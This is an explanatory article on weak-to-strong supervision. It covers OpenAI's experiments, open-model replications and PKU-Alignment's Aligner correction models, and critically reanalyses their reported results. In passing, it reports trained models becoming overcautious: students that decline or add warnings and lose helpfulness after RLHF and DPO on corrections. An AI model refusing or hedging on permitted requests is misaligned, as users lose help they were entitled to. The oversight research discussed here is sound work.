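# PKU-Alignment's Aligner as a test of weak-to-strong supervision

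## What problem do weak-to-strong experiments stand in for, and what did OpenAI find?

Weak-to-strong generalization occurs when a capable model trained on a less capable model's labels performs better than the less capable model. Researchers at OpenAI reported it in December 2023 and proposed it as a way to study how people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Aligner, a small model from Peking University that rewrites the answers of other, often larger models, is a later attempt at the same problem.

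### Supervising work that nobody can check

A pretrained model has learned to predict text but does not readily follow instructions, so developers train it further, which is called fine-tuning. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model on example answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers, a separate "reward model" learns to predict which ones they prefer, and developers train the main model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the main model on the preferred and rejected answers without a reward model. All of these methods normally depend on someone who can write a good answer or recognise one.

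For some future systems, there may be no one who can reliably judge the output. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, give the example of an assistant that writes a million lines of very complicated code. Human reviewers could not reliably tell whether the code does what the user wanted or is safe to run. Their labels would contain mistakes, and it is unclear how a model trained on those labels would behave in cases the reviewers cannot judge.

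Nobody had a broadly superhuman system to experiment on in 2023. "We cannot directly study this problem today," OpenAI acknowledged in *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), the announcement that came with the paper. Burns and colleagues therefore used a small language model in place of the human supervisor and a large one in place of the superhuman system. The small model gets many questions wrong that the large one could get right. Because the researchers have the correct answers, they can measure what the large model learned from the small model's flawed answers. They acknowledge that the analogy is imperfect, partly because future models may copy human errors more easily than their large models copied those of small ones.

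### The procedure

For each task the experiment runs as follows.

1. Fine-tune a small pretrained model on correct labels. This is the weak supervisor.
2. Have the weak supervisor label new examples that it did not train on. Some of its labels will be wrong.
3. Fine-tune a large pretrained model on those labels. This is the strong student.
4. Fine-tune another copy of the large model on correct labels. Its score is the strong ceiling, which Burns and colleagues treat as a measure of everything the strong model knows about the task.

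The last step is only for measurement. If no human could evaluate a system's work, there would be no correct labels to train it on.

The researchers then test all three models against correct answers and compute the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{supervisor}}$$

If the supervisor scores 60%, the student scores 72% and the ceiling is 80%, the student has closed 12 points of a 20-point gap, so the PGR is 60%. The PGR is zero if the student does no better than its supervisor, and 100% if it does as well as it would have after training on correct labels. Because PGR is a ratio, it doesn't show how large the gap is. It would also be 60% if the supervisor scored 78% and the student 79.2%, with the same ceiling.

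It is not obvious that the figure should ever rise above zero, because step 3 trains the student to reproduce the supervisor's labels, including the errors. A student that did this perfectly would get the same score as its supervisor.

### What OpenAI found

Burns and colleagues used a series of pretrained models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which took roughly ten million times as much compute to pretrain as the smallest. A "GPT-2-level" supervisor is a small model from this family at about GPT-2's level, not GPT-2 itself.

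They tried three kinds of task. The first was 22 standard language benchmarks, covering areas such as ethics, commonsense reasoning and sentiment, which they converted into two-way classification problems. Plain fine-tuning on weak labels worked well on these. PGR was above 20% even when very weak models supervised far larger students, and it was often above 50% for the largest students. PGR also rose with student size, which is encouraging for extrapolating to still larger gaps between supervisor and student.

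Results were weaker on chess puzzles, where the model must name the best move in a position. PGR was near zero with the smallest supervisors and could exceed 40% when supervisor and student were close in size. For a given supervisor, PGR fell as the student grew. Some students of very weak supervisors did worse than the same model without fine-tuning, so poor supervision can reduce an ability the model already had.

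The third task was reward modelling on the data OpenAI used for ChatGPT, where the model predicts which of two responses to a user a human labeller preferred. PGR was usually about 10% and almost never above 20%, even when the gap between supervisor and student was fairly small. This task is the closest of the three to actual alignment work, since RLHF depends on a reward model. Burns and colleagues concluded that plain RLHF will probably scale poorly to superhuman models.

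They also looked for ways to raise the PGR, and the largest gain came from an auxiliary confidence loss. A loss is the quantity that training tries to reduce. Ordinarily it measures only how far the student's predictions lie from the supervisor's labels. The modified version adds a term that reinforces the student's own predictions, even where they contradict the supervisor:

$$L_{\text{conf}} = (1-\alpha)\,\text{CE}\big(f(x), f_w(x)\big) + \alpha\,\text{CE}\big(f(x), \hat f_t(x)\big)$$

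Here $f(x)$ is the student's probability that the answer to question $x$ is yes, $f_w(x)$ is the supervisor's probability, and $\hat f_t(x)$ is the student's prediction rounded to 0 or 1. CE is cross-entropy, a standard penalty for the distance between a prediction and a target. The weight $\alpha$ rises from zero over the first fifth of training, to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the rest.

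The formula trains the student on a blend of the supervisor's prediction and its own. Suppose the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 0.4, while the student favours "yes", so its prediction rounds to 1. With $\alpha$ at 0.75, the target becomes 0.25 × 0.4 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.85, and training pushes the student towards its own answer. The same calculation would also reinforce the student's answer if it were confidently wrong.

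When a GPT-2-level model supervised GPT-4 on the language tasks, this loss typically raised the PGR to nearly 80%. OpenAI described the resulting model as between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. It is hard to tell how much the loss itself contributed, because the paper gives different figures for plain fine-tuning. According to the introduction, plain fine-tuning recovered about half the gap for this pairing, but the detailed results give a median of about 25% for the smallest supervisor with the largest student. The loss did slightly worse than plain fine-tuning for smaller students, and it did not work on the ChatGPT preference data. Its rounding threshold also assumes a known balance between classes, which is practical only when there are few possible answers, so the method does not directly apply to models that write free text.

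In chess, it helped to train a series of progressively larger models, each on labels from the one before. This "bootstrapping" gave only small gains on the language tasks and none in reward modelling. For reward modelling, PGR rose by about 10 to 20 points when the student first trained to predict the text of the conversations, without seeing which responses people had preferred. Burns and colleagues call their methods proofs of concept, and none worked on every task.

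### Why a student might beat its supervisor

Their explanation is that weak labels elicit knowledge the student already has, so the supervisor does not need to teach it anything new. A model that can write complicated code, for example, should already have some internal representation of whether code does what the user asked. On this view, the labels only have to indicate which of the model's existing concepts is wanted. Elicitation is easier when that concept is "salient", meaning prominent in the model's internal representations.

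Some of their measurements fit this well. Larger students reproduced the supervisor's errors less often than smaller students did, although they had more capacity to learn them. Another test used a linear probe, a very simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations. On a subset of the language tasks, a probe trained on correct labels reached 72% accuracy on the model before fine-tuning, compared with 82% for full fine-tuning. After the researchers fine-tuned the model on weak labels, the same kind of probe reached 78%, so training on flawed labels had made the correct answers easier to read from the activations.

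The students still copied errors. When the gap between the models was large, the student's accuracy in reward modelling often rose and then fell within the first pass through the data. The kind of error also mattered. In a simplified experiment, Burns and colleagues replaced the supervisor's mistakes with the same number of random ones, and the student became much more accurate than its labels because random mistakes have no pattern to learn. When they set up the experiment so that the student could reproduce the supervisor exactly, the student barely outperformed the supervisor. A good PGR therefore reflects both what the student knows and how hard the supervisor's mistakes are to imitate.

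Later work has mostly strengthened the case that pretraining is essential. In *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested hundreds of snapshots taken during the pretraining of two open model families, Pythia and OLMo. Early snapshots failed to surpass their supervisors, and the ability to do so emerged fairly abruptly as pretraining continued. In *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Awano and Suzuki (2026) proved for a simplified two-layer network that a weak supervisor can draw out a feature that pretraining had only roughly located. Their proof assumes the network starts with this rough knowledge, so it shows that elicitation can work this way, but not whether it does in a large language model.

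*An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists rival theories that credit the student's greater capacity, stronger regularization (constraints that keep a model from fitting its labels too closely) or stopping training early. Yao and colleagues accept that the effect can arise without pretraining under particular assumptions. For language models, elicitation looks like the best-supported explanation, though probably not a complete one.

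### Replications with open models

OpenAI's models were not public, so later work by EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, is a useful check. Its team had Qwen1.5 0.5B supervise Llama 3 8B, which has sixteen times as many parameters. Every model was already almost perfect on four of the 25 datasets they used, and the student beat its supervisor on all of the other 21. The basic effect is therefore not limited to the GPT-4 family.

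The confidence loss beat the ordinary loss on 16 of the 21 datasets, but the advantage was not statistically significant (p = 0.135 on one test and 0.079 on another). This does not contradict OpenAI's finding, because EleutherAI estimates that its pair of models falls in a size range where OpenAI's own curves show little benefit. EleutherAI also tried retraining the student on its own improved labels, two other loss functions, and probes to filter or replace doubtful labels, but none of these helped consistently. It suggested that plain weak-to-strong training may already elicit nearly all of the strong model's knowledge about these tasks. That seems too strong a conclusion to draw from some failed interventions, since any student that falls short of its ceiling has left some of that knowledge unrecovered.

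In *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, Mallen and Belrose (2024) of EleutherAI then asked what happens when a few good labels are affordable. They used the same two models for most of their experiments and assumed that a weak label costs a tenth as much as a good one. With a budget that would buy a few hundred good labels, the best plan was to train on many weak labels first and some good ones afterwards. They too found the confidence loss "not particularly effective".

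PGR is still used, and a 2026 study shows how much it can depend on the setting. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat supervise Qwen3-4B-Base on chat preferences, a task close to reward modelling. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning earlier methods and reached a PGR of 23%. Nine AI agents running Claude Opus 4.6 reached 97% after five days. The agents could submit predictions without limit and receive a PGR computed from the correct labels, feedback a real weak supervisor would lack. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method also recovered 94% of the gap in mathematics and 47% in coding. One of the agents' leading methods produced a gain of only half a point, which was within the noise, when the team tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with production training infrastructure.

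### Better generalization or better labels

Weak-to-strong generalization accepts the supervisor's poor labels and relies on the student to generalize well from them, while scalable oversight tries to improve the supervision. For example, a person might ask one model to criticise another's answer before judging it, or split a hard task into parts that are easy to check. Ansh Radhakrishnan, in *scalable oversight and weak to strong generalization*, calls the two methods "two orthogonal approaches to the same problem" and argues that researchers should combine them freely.

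Researchers don't agree on whether "scalable oversight" includes weak-to-strong methods. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, treats them as separate, while Mallen and Belrose use a broader definition that includes them. The narrower definition is more informative here because the two approaches fail in different ways. Scalable oversight fails when the supervisor, even with assistance, still cannot tell good work from bad, whereas weak-to-strong training fails when the student learns something other than what the supervisor meant, which the supervisor may be unable to notice.

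Jan Leike, who co-wrote the OpenAI paper, took up that second danger in *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight*. Leike would rather avoid the "leap of faith on generalization" involved in using the method on tasks that nobody can evaluate. One combination Leike proposes is to have people compare answers with AI assistance, which improves the labels, and then train a strong reward model on those comparisons with weak-to-strong techniques. Another is to train a model through scalable oversight and use the weak-to-strong reward model as a separate check on the result.

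## How does an Aligner correct a stronger model, and where does its judgment come from?

An Aligner takes a question and another model's answer and writes a corrected answer. The upstream model, which wrote the original, does not change. Since an Aligner needs only the upstream model's text, it can correct models such as GPT-4 whose parameters are not public, and a single Aligner can work with many models.

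Before *Aligner*, Vernikos, Bražinskas and colleagues (2023) trained a 250-million-parameter model to rewrite the output of a 62-billion-parameter one, with gains on four text-generation tasks. They reported this in *Small Language Models Improve Giants by Rewriting Their Outputs*. In *Aligner*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2024) applied correction to helpfulness and safety. The paper appeared at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, in 2024, and its first preprint, posted that February, contains some results that the published version leaves out.

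### Learning to edit

The training data consists of triples: a question $x$, an original answer $y_o$ and a corrected answer $y_c$. The prompt contains the question and the original answer, with an instruction to make the answer more helpful and harmless. The model then learns to produce the correction. This is ordinary SFT with a different input, and the loss is

$$L(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \mu_\phi(y_c \mid y_o, x)\big]$$

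Here $\mu_\phi(y_c \mid y_o, x)$ is the probability that the Aligner, with parameters $\phi$, assigns to the correction $y_c$ given the question $x$ and the original answer $y_o$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the training triples. The loss falls as the Aligner assigns more probability to the corrections in the data.

Ji and colleagues justify this loss by treating the upstream model and the Aligner as one system. The probability that the system outputs $y_c$ is a sum over every answer $y_k$ the upstream model might have written first, and a sum of probabilities is at least as large as any one of its terms:

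$$\pi'(y_c \mid x) = \sum_k \mu_\phi(y_c \mid y_k, x)\,\pi(y_k \mid x) \;\ge\; \mu_\phi(y_c \mid y_o, x)\,\pi(y_o \mid x)$$

Taking negative logarithms gives an upper bound on the SFT loss of the whole system. Only the $\mu_\phi$ part of the bound depends on the Aligner, so training can lower the bound without access to the upstream model's probabilities.

Before this, the researchers can warm up the Aligner on triples in which the "correction" is the original answer. The model first learns to copy, and then only has to learn what to change. The researchers compare this to residual networks, image-recognition models in which each layer learns an adjustment to its input instead of a whole new output. In the preprint's tests, a warm-up on 10,000 of the 50,000 training examples worked relatively well, but Ji and colleagues say they commonly skip the step.

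"Aligner: Efficient Alignment by Learning to Correct" argues that a small model can do the job because correcting an answer is easier than writing one. The upstream model has already supplied the content, so the Aligner can focus on whether the answer is helpful and safe. This is plausible when the fault is a missing warning or a curt tone, but less so for a long proof with one wrong step, where finding the mistake may take as much skill as avoiding it.

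There is some evidence that an Aligner learns when to edit. Ji and colleagues found a direction in a 7-billion-parameter Aligner's internal activations that separates copying from correcting. When they added more or less of it, the amount of rewriting changed roughly in proportion. The difference between copying and correcting appeared mainly in the early layers, which suggests that the model determines how much to change before it writes.

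In one of PKU-Alignment's examples, a parent is angry that their daughter watched YouTube against instructions. Alpaca-7B, a small model without safety training, answered, "You should take away her tablet privileges as a consequence for disobeying you." Aligner-7B replaced this sentence with a 95-word answer that acknowledges the parent's anger, recommends an honest conversation instead of taking the tablet privileges away, and suggests a way for the daughter to earn them back.

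The new answer recommends against the original advice, which goes well beyond fixing a mistake. Aligner-7B's preference for conversation over punishment must have come from its base model or its training data.

### Who wrote the corrections

Ji and colleagues collected about 27,000 questions from public datasets and had eight open models answer them, the largest with 33 billion parameters. GPT-4, Llama2-70B-Chat and human annotators then revised the answers. After filtering, about 50,000 triples of question, original answer and revised answer remained. None of the original answers came from GPT-4, Claude 2 or Llama2-70B-Chat, so an Aligner that improves those models' answers has generalized to answers unlike the ones it trained on.

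The paper reports that people wrote about 27% of the corrections, GPT-4 43% and Llama2-70B-Chat 7%. These figures add up to only 77% because they are shares of the raw data before filtering. As shares of the corrections alone, the figures are about 35% for people, 56% for GPT-4 and 9% for Llama2-70B-Chat.

The instructions also differed. GPT-4 received the question, the answer, a set of rules and a critique of how the answer broke them. It had to remove harmful content with as few changes as possible and without adding information. Human annotators first wrote a harmless answer and then a correction aimed at helpfulness.

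An Aligner is a weak supervisor in that it is small and would do worse than most of the upstream models if it had to answer the questions alone. It can still count as weak after learning from a better source, since Burns and colleagues trained their weak supervisors on correct labels. But those supervisors still made many mistakes that the student could have avoided, and it is not clear that an Aligner's judgment of helpfulness and harm is worse than that of the models it corrects. When Aligner-7B edits Alpaca-7B's answers, much of the judgment it passes on comes from GPT-4, a far more capable model than Alpaca-7B.

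GPT-4 is the more informative upstream model, because no model stronger than GPT-4 contributed to the training data. But the corrector still had advantages that GPT-4 lacks when it answers a user directly. People wrote a third of the corrections, and GPT-4 was given rules and a critique when it wrote its own.

The method may not require corrections from a stronger model. Ji and colleagues also trained an Aligner on HH-RLHF, a public dataset of human preferences, using the rejected answer as the original and the preferred one as the correction. Alpaca-7B with this Aligner beat a version of Alpaca-7B trained with DPO on the same data. Running this Aligner on GPT-4 would have been a better test of weak supervision, but Ji and colleagues did not do so.

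### Who judged the results

GPT-4 was also the main judge. It compared the original and corrected answers once for helpfulness and once for harm, and its instructions discouraged it from declaring a draw. *Preference Leakage* (2025) reports experiments in which language-model judges favoured models trained on data from the judge itself or a related model. GPT-4 may therefore have favoured an Aligner trained largely on GPT-4's corrections.

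In reply, Ji and colleagues point to human checks. Annotators reviewed GPT-4's verdicts, and quality inspectors checked samples of up to 500. The inspectors agreed with the research team 85% of the time and with the annotators 82% of the time, while the annotators agreed with the team 80% of the time. People mostly agreed with one another, but these figures don't measure how often they would have agreed with GPT-4 without first seeing its verdict and reasons.

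A double-blind human evaluation in the published paper addresses the concern about leakage better. For four upstream models corrected by Aligner-2B, the human scores for helpfulness and harmlessness were all within four percentage points of the scores GPT-4 gave as judge. When the upstream model was GPT-4, for example, people put the helpfulness gain at 14.0% and GPT-4 put it at 12.5%. Leakage therefore probably doesn't explain the main results, at least for those four models.

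Judges may also be biased toward longer answers. Corrections raised the average length of GPT-4's answers from 80 to 128 and of Claude 2's from 26 to 90, while Llama2-70B-Chat's fell from 286 to 210. Length can't explain every gain, but Claude 2 had both the largest proportional increase in length and the largest helpfulness gain from Aligner-7B on safety questions. On AlpacaEval, a public leaderboard that adjusts for length, adding Aligner-2B raised GPT-4 Turbo's score from 55.0% to 58.3%, which suggests a real but modest improvement.

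### What the percentages mean

Most of the results are net win rates:

$$\text{net win rate} = \frac{\text{wins} - \text{losses}}{\text{wins} + \text{draws} + \text{losses}}$$

According to the preprint, when Aligner-7B corrected GPT-4's answers to BeaverTails, a set of 700 safety-related questions, the judge rated the corrected answer more helpful 284 times and less helpful 154 times, with 259 draws. Ji and colleagues report the net win rate, (284 − 154) / 697, as +18.6%. This is the difference between how often the judge preferred the correction (41% of cases) and how often it preferred the original (22%), not a measure of how much the answers improved.

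Unlike PGR, a net win rate has no ceiling score to compare with, and it does not measure the size of an improvement, since a slightly better answer and a much better one both count as one win. A score near zero can mean either that the corrections made little difference or that wins and losses nearly cancelled out. On harmlessness, Aligner-7B's corrections of Llama2-70B-Chat tied with the original answers in 639 of 698 BeaverTails comparisons, for a score of +2.4%. On helpfulness for HarmfulQA, a second set of harmful questions, the corrections won 256 comparisons and lost 302, for a score of −6.6%.

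According to the published paper's abstract, Aligner-7B improved helpfulness by an average of 68.9% across eleven upstream models. This is the mean of two columns in the results, 82.5% for empathy in emotional conversations and 55.2% for dialogue summaries. On the two safety question sets, helpfulness rose by 27.6% and 16.1%, an average of 21.9%. The paper's conclusion gives GPT-4's helpfulness gain of 17.5% right after the 68.9%, but GPT-4's figure comes from the safety questions, so the two are not comparable.

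The empathy result probably also reflects training specifically for empathy. In the preprint, the ordinary Aligner-7B made answers from GPT-4 and Llama2-70B-Chat less empathetic (−10.1% and −17.9%). Ji and colleagues then trained it on another 4,300 emotional conversations, with corrections by GPT-4 and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, and the scores rose to +51.3% and +35.9%. The published paper lists an empathy training set of the same size. The 21.9% is a better guide to what general correction training achieves.

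### What an Aligner adds to a strong model

On the safety questions, Aligner-7B improved GPT-4 by 17.5% in helpfulness and 26.9% in harmlessness. Ji and colleagues attribute these gains largely to refusals, because commercial models often decline unsafe questions without explanation. When asked for brothels in Tokyo, GPT-4 replied only that it could not assist. Aligner-13B also refused, but it gave reasons and suggested local events as a way to meet people. A judge may reasonably call that answer more helpful, but writing it required no knowledge that GPT-4 lacked.

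The gains nearly disappear on tests of knowledge and reasoning. With Aligner-7B, GPT-4 improved by 0.11% on MATH, a set of high-school competition problems, by 0.72% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, and by 1.89% on HumanEval, a set of programming tasks. It got 1.2% worse on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. Weaker models gained more in mathematics, and Llama2-7B-Chat improved by 12.83%. But where accuracy was low, Ji and colleagues compared the quality of the solution steps, so some of that gain may not come from more correct answers.

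A simpler alternative is to ask the upstream model to revise its own answer. The preprint tests this with prompts from Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of having a model revise its answers according to written principles. The table shows net win rates against the original answers, averaged over the two safety question sets, for seven of the eleven models.

| Upstream model | Aligner-7B: helpfulness | Aligner-7B: harmlessness | Self-revision: helpfulness | Self-revision: harmlessness |
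|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | +17.5% | +26.9% | +20.1% | +9.6% |
| GPT-3.5 | +8.9% | +8.1% | −1.7% | +1.1% |
| Claude 2 | +63.9% | +36.2% | −1.6% | +1.6% |
| Alpaca-7B | +36.5% | +58.9% | −20.0% | +24.1% |
| Vicuna-33B | +25.0% | +44.7% | +34.4% | +11.2% |
| Llama2-13B-Chat | +17.8% | +19.4% | −0.5% | +27.4% |
| Llama2-70B-Chat | −0.7% | +3.3% | +48.5% | +9.0% |

Aligner-7B improved helpfulness more than self-revision did for eight of the eleven models. The exceptions were GPT-4 and the two largest open models, Vicuna-33B and Llama2-70B-Chat. Self-revision depends on how well a model follows the instruction to revise, and it made the answers of small models such as Alpaca-7B worse. If models keep getting better at following that instruction, a small external corrector may add less to stronger ones, although Aligner-7B still did better than self-revision for Claude 2 and GPT-3.5. The published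 paper makes this comparison for only four models and omits Llama2-70B-Chat, where the result was least favourable to Aligner-7B.

Ji and colleagues offer two explanations for the poor result on Llama2-70B-Chat. The model's answers were already good and it seldom refused outright, so there was little to fix. It had also written part of the Aligner's training data, so they concluded that correcting it had to some extent "reached the upper limits of the capabilities of the Aligner series".

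Other results suggest that this was not a firm limit. Aligner-7B's helpfulness score on Llama2-70B-Chat rose from −9.2% with 20,000 training examples to −0.7% with 50,000, and an Aligner with 70 billion parameters reached +20.1%. The published paper's Aligner-2B, built on Google's Gemma instead of Llama 2, gained 17.8% and 21.3% on the two question sets, so the choice of base model evidently matters as well as size. The Aligner-2B result is also the best evidence that a small corrector can improve a much larger model, since Llama2-70B-Chat has about 35 times as many parameters and blind human judges saw a similar gain.

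Self-revision still produced a larger helpfulness gain for Llama2-70B-Chat than any of these Aligners, but the two methods can work together. When an Aligner corrected answers that Llama2-70B-Chat had already revised, the result beat self-revision alone by 28.5% in helpfulness. Correction helped the revised answers much more than Aligner-7B had helped the originals. The reason is not obvious, but self-revision may have left clutter that an Aligner could remove.

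### Correcting one sentence at a time

An Aligner receives an answer only after the stronger upstream model has finished it. If an early step in a calculation is wrong, everything after it may be wrong too, and the small model has to repair all of it. *Stream Aligner* (Lou, Ji and colleagues, 2025) corrects the answer as it is being written. The upstream model writes a sentence, the corrector keeps or rewrites it, and the upstream model continues from the corrected text, so the upstream model does most of the remaining work.

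GPT-4, Llama3-70B-Instruct and Qwen1.5-110B-Chat generated the corrections in the training data, and GPT-4 also judged the results. According to the abstract, a 2-billion-parameter Stream Aligner improved Llama2-70B-Chat by 41.2% in helpfulness and 36.0% in harmlessness. Both figures come from round 7 of the correction process. In six of the seven settings from round 0 to round 6, the corrected answers were more harmful than the originals, by as much as 32.7%. Helpfulness peaked at +76.1% in round 3 and had fallen to +9.9% by round 10. The abstract's figures therefore reflect one favourable stopping point, and a user would need some way of knowing when to stop.

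The mathematics results are easier to interpret because GPT-4 only had to compare each answer with a known solution. An 8-billion-parameter Stream Aligner raised Llama3-70B-Instruct's accuracy on MATH problems by 3.5%. A 70-billion-parameter version raised it by 3.6% after 15 rounds and at most 4.1% after 20. Lou and colleagues take the small difference as a sign that the corrector draws out knowledge the upstream model already has, much as Burns and colleagues explained their own results. The corrector's size mattered more with the smaller Llama3-8B-Instruct as the upstream model, where the 8-billion-parameter version added 11.3% and the 2-billion-parameter version added 6.1%.

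## What happened when stronger models were trained on an Aligner's corrections?

In most of the Aligner experiments, the upstream model stays unchanged and the user receives the corrected answer. Ji and colleagues also ran an experiment closer to OpenAI's, in which they trained the upstream model on the corrected answers. They call this weak-to-strong correction and present it as a new form of weak-to-strong generalization.

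The experiment became less prominent between versions of the paper. In February 2024, Ji and colleagues subtitled their first preprint "Achieving Efficient Alignment through Weak-to-Strong Correction" and described the experiment in the main text. The NeurIPS version moves the experiment to an appendix and presents Aligner mainly as an efficient way to align many different models. The phrase "robust weak-to-strong generalization" still appears in the main text, but there it refers to Aligner correcting the answers of strong models such as GPT-4 without training them. This does not meet OpenAI's definition of weak-to-strong generalization, because there is no student model.

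### Standing on the strong model's shoulders

In OpenAI's experiments, the weak supervisor works out each label by itself, whereas an Aligner sees another model's answer before it writes the label. Ji and colleagues compare this to Newton's remark about seeing further by standing on the shoulders of giants, with the strong student as the giant.

If a user asks how to get rid of old pesticide, a small model answering alone might get the chemistry wrong. But if a large model has already written a draft with the right details, the small model may only need to add a missing warning. The corrected answer, which is used as the training label, then contains knowledge that the small model lacks.

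Ji and colleagues argue that training the student on corrected versions of its own answers eases a trade-off in OpenAI's method, where a student that imitates its supervisor too closely loses some of its ability. A corrected answer already contains much of the student's own reasoning, so the student should lose less ability by imitating it. This works only if the Aligner leaves the good parts of the draft alone. If the Aligner misses a mistake, the student trains on that mistake as though it were correct.

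### The training results

The students were models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters that had been trained to follow instructions on Alpaca's 52,000 examples but had no safety training. Aligner-7B supplied the corrections for the two smaller students and Aligner-13B for the largest. The student learned to reproduce the corrected answer in SFT, and to prefer it to the original in RLHF and DPO.

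GPT-4 then compared each trained student with the same model before this training. The table gives the net win rates Ji and colleagues report, averaged over BeaverTails and HarmfulQA.

| Student | Source of labels | Training | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | Aligner-7B | SFT | +14.0% | +63.7% |
| Alpaca-7B | Aligner-7B | RLHF | −38.9% | +62.6% |
| Alpaca-7B | Aligner-7B | DPO | −51.3% | +57.1% |
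| Alpaca2-13B | Aligner-7B | SFT | +28.4% | +59.6% |
| Alpaca2-13B | Aligner-7B | RLHF | +21.6% | +43.9% |
| Alpaca2-13B | Aligner-7B | DPO | −9.6% | +68.4% |
| Alpaca2-70B | Aligner-13B | SFT | +8.2% | +61.6% |

SFT improved both harmlessness and helpfulness for every student. The harmlessness gains were large and similar across sizes, while the helpfulness gains were smaller and did not rise or fall steadily with size.

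The large harmlessness gains are less impressive than they look. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that safety is easier to assess than helpfulness and that a model can become safer through "simple rejection". The students started with no safety training, and both test sets consist of questions about harmful subjects, so a student that routinely declined or added warnings would score highly. There are no results for the trained students on ordinary questions, mathematics or coding, where excessive caution or a loss of ability would be easier to see.

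RLHF and DPO made Alpaca-7B much less helpful. Ji and colleagues attribute this to cautious answers that contain little information. They suggest that training a reward model and optimizing against it adds noise and loses information, whereas SFT trains directly on the labels. But this can't explain the DPO results, because DPO has no separate reward model and did worse than RLHF on helpfulness at both model sizes. Another possible explanation is that the student learned to be more cautious than the corrections themselves. Both methods train on the difference between two answers, and the corrected answers may differ from the originals mainly in being more cautious.

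The helpfulness and harmlessness results for Alpaca2-13B with RLHF may be swapped. In the raw counts that Ji and colleagues give for BeaverTails, the comparison between this trained student and the original model had 324 draws on helpfulness and 50 on harmlessness, while the other such comparisons had 16 to 125 on helpfulness and 248 to 312 on harmlessness. Swapping the results back would make the averages about +9% for helpfulness and +57% for harmlessness.

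### Did the students do better than their supervision?

Ji and colleagues count the experiment as a success if the student performs better after training than before, whereas OpenAI tests whether the student outperforms its supervisor. The difference matters because a student can improve just by imitating good labels, without generalizing beyond them.

The preprint contains a comparison closer to OpenAI's. Ji and colleagues had GPT-4 compare each SFT-trained student's answers with the Aligner's corrected versions of the original model's answers. If the training labels were corrections of the same kind, this shows whether the student did better than its supervision.

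| Student | Corrected vs original answers: helpfulness | Corrected vs original answers: harmlessness | Trained student vs corrected answers: helpfulness | Trained student vs corrected answers: harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | +6.2% | +64.6% | −15.1% | +5.4% |
| Alpaca2-13B | +39.8% | +59.8% | −10.4% | +4.1% |
| Alpaca2-70B | +38.3% | +58.6% | −53.1% | +8.9% |

All three students were less helpful but slightly more harmless than the corrected answers. Of these results, only the small harmlessness gains resemble weak-to-strong generalization in OpenAI's sense, and they may just reflect extra caution.

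The largest student, Alpaca2-70B, did worst on helpfulness. Correcting the model's answers made them 38.3% more helpful, but training it on corrections produced a gain of only 8.2%. A developer who wanted helpful answers would have done better to keep running the Aligner than to train the model on its corrections.

### Whose answers did the Aligner correct?

The versions of the paper differ on how the researchers made the training data. According to the note under the published results, Alpaca-7B wrote the original answers and Aligner-7B corrected them. But the diagram in the same appendix shows the Aligner correcting the strong model's own response. In the preprint, Ji and colleagues likewise describe training on answers from "the original strong models" and the Aligner's revisions of them. When they explain why RLHF generally did better than DPO, they also assume that the data came from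 the upstream model's own output.

The note cannot be right for every student, since the labels for Alpaca2-70B came from Aligner-13B. It may describe only the smallest student, Alpaca-7B, which would then have been trained on corrections of its own answers. That makes the diagram's version more likely, although the results for Alpaca2-70B give some reason for doubt. After training, Alpaca2-70B was much less helpful than the corrected versions of its own answers, which would be surprising if it had been trained on those light edits. Training on corrected answers from a 7-billion-parameter model could explain the gap.

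Ji and colleagues publicly released training code, Aligner models and a dataset of questions, answers and corrections. These materials are for training an Aligner, and they do not show which answers were used to train each student.

If the Aligner corrected the students' own answers, the experiment tests the "shoulders of giants" argument, because the weak model supplied only the edits and the student supplied the rest of the text. The results would then provide little evidence about whether a student can do better than labels that a weaker model wrote alone.

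If the Aligner corrected Alpaca-7B's answers, the two larger students learned from text written entirely by smaller models. That would be much closer to OpenAI's design, and it would leave the "shoulders of giants" argument untested for those students. It would also change the meaning of the previous table, because the 70-billion-parameter student did worse than corrections of its own answers but might still have done better than corrections of Alpaca-7B's answers. Ji and colleagues do not report that comparison.

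Both cases also differ from OpenAI's design, in which the supervisor labels new examples. According to the published note, the students' questions came from the Aligner's training set, so the Aligner had already trained on corrections to the same questions. That training set also included answers from Alpaca-7B and Alpaca2-13B. The Aligner may therefore have partly reproduced corrections it had already seen, and its labels were probably better than those it would write for new questions.

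### How weak was the supervisor?

Aligner-7B is the same size as the smallest student and about half the size of the 13-billion-parameter one. The widest gap is between Aligner-13B and Alpaca2-70B, which has about five times as many parameters, though OpenAI tested far wider gaps. Alpaca2-70B is the best test of supervision across a gap in size, but Ji and colleagues report only SFT results for it.

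A small gap would matter less if we could compute the PGR, the share of the gap that the student closed. But Ji and colleagues don't report how well an Aligner answers the questions on its own, or a ceiling for the larger students. They could have measured that ceiling by training the same larger models on the corrections by people and GPT-4 that they used to train the Aligner.

The net win rates can't substitute for a missing direct comparison, because they do not lie on a single scale. For Alpaca-7B, the corrected answers beat the originals by 6.2% in helpfulness, and the trained student's answers beat the originals by 14.0%. Subtracting one rate from the other would put the student about eight points ahead of the corrected answers, but it lost to them by 15.1% in the direct comparison.

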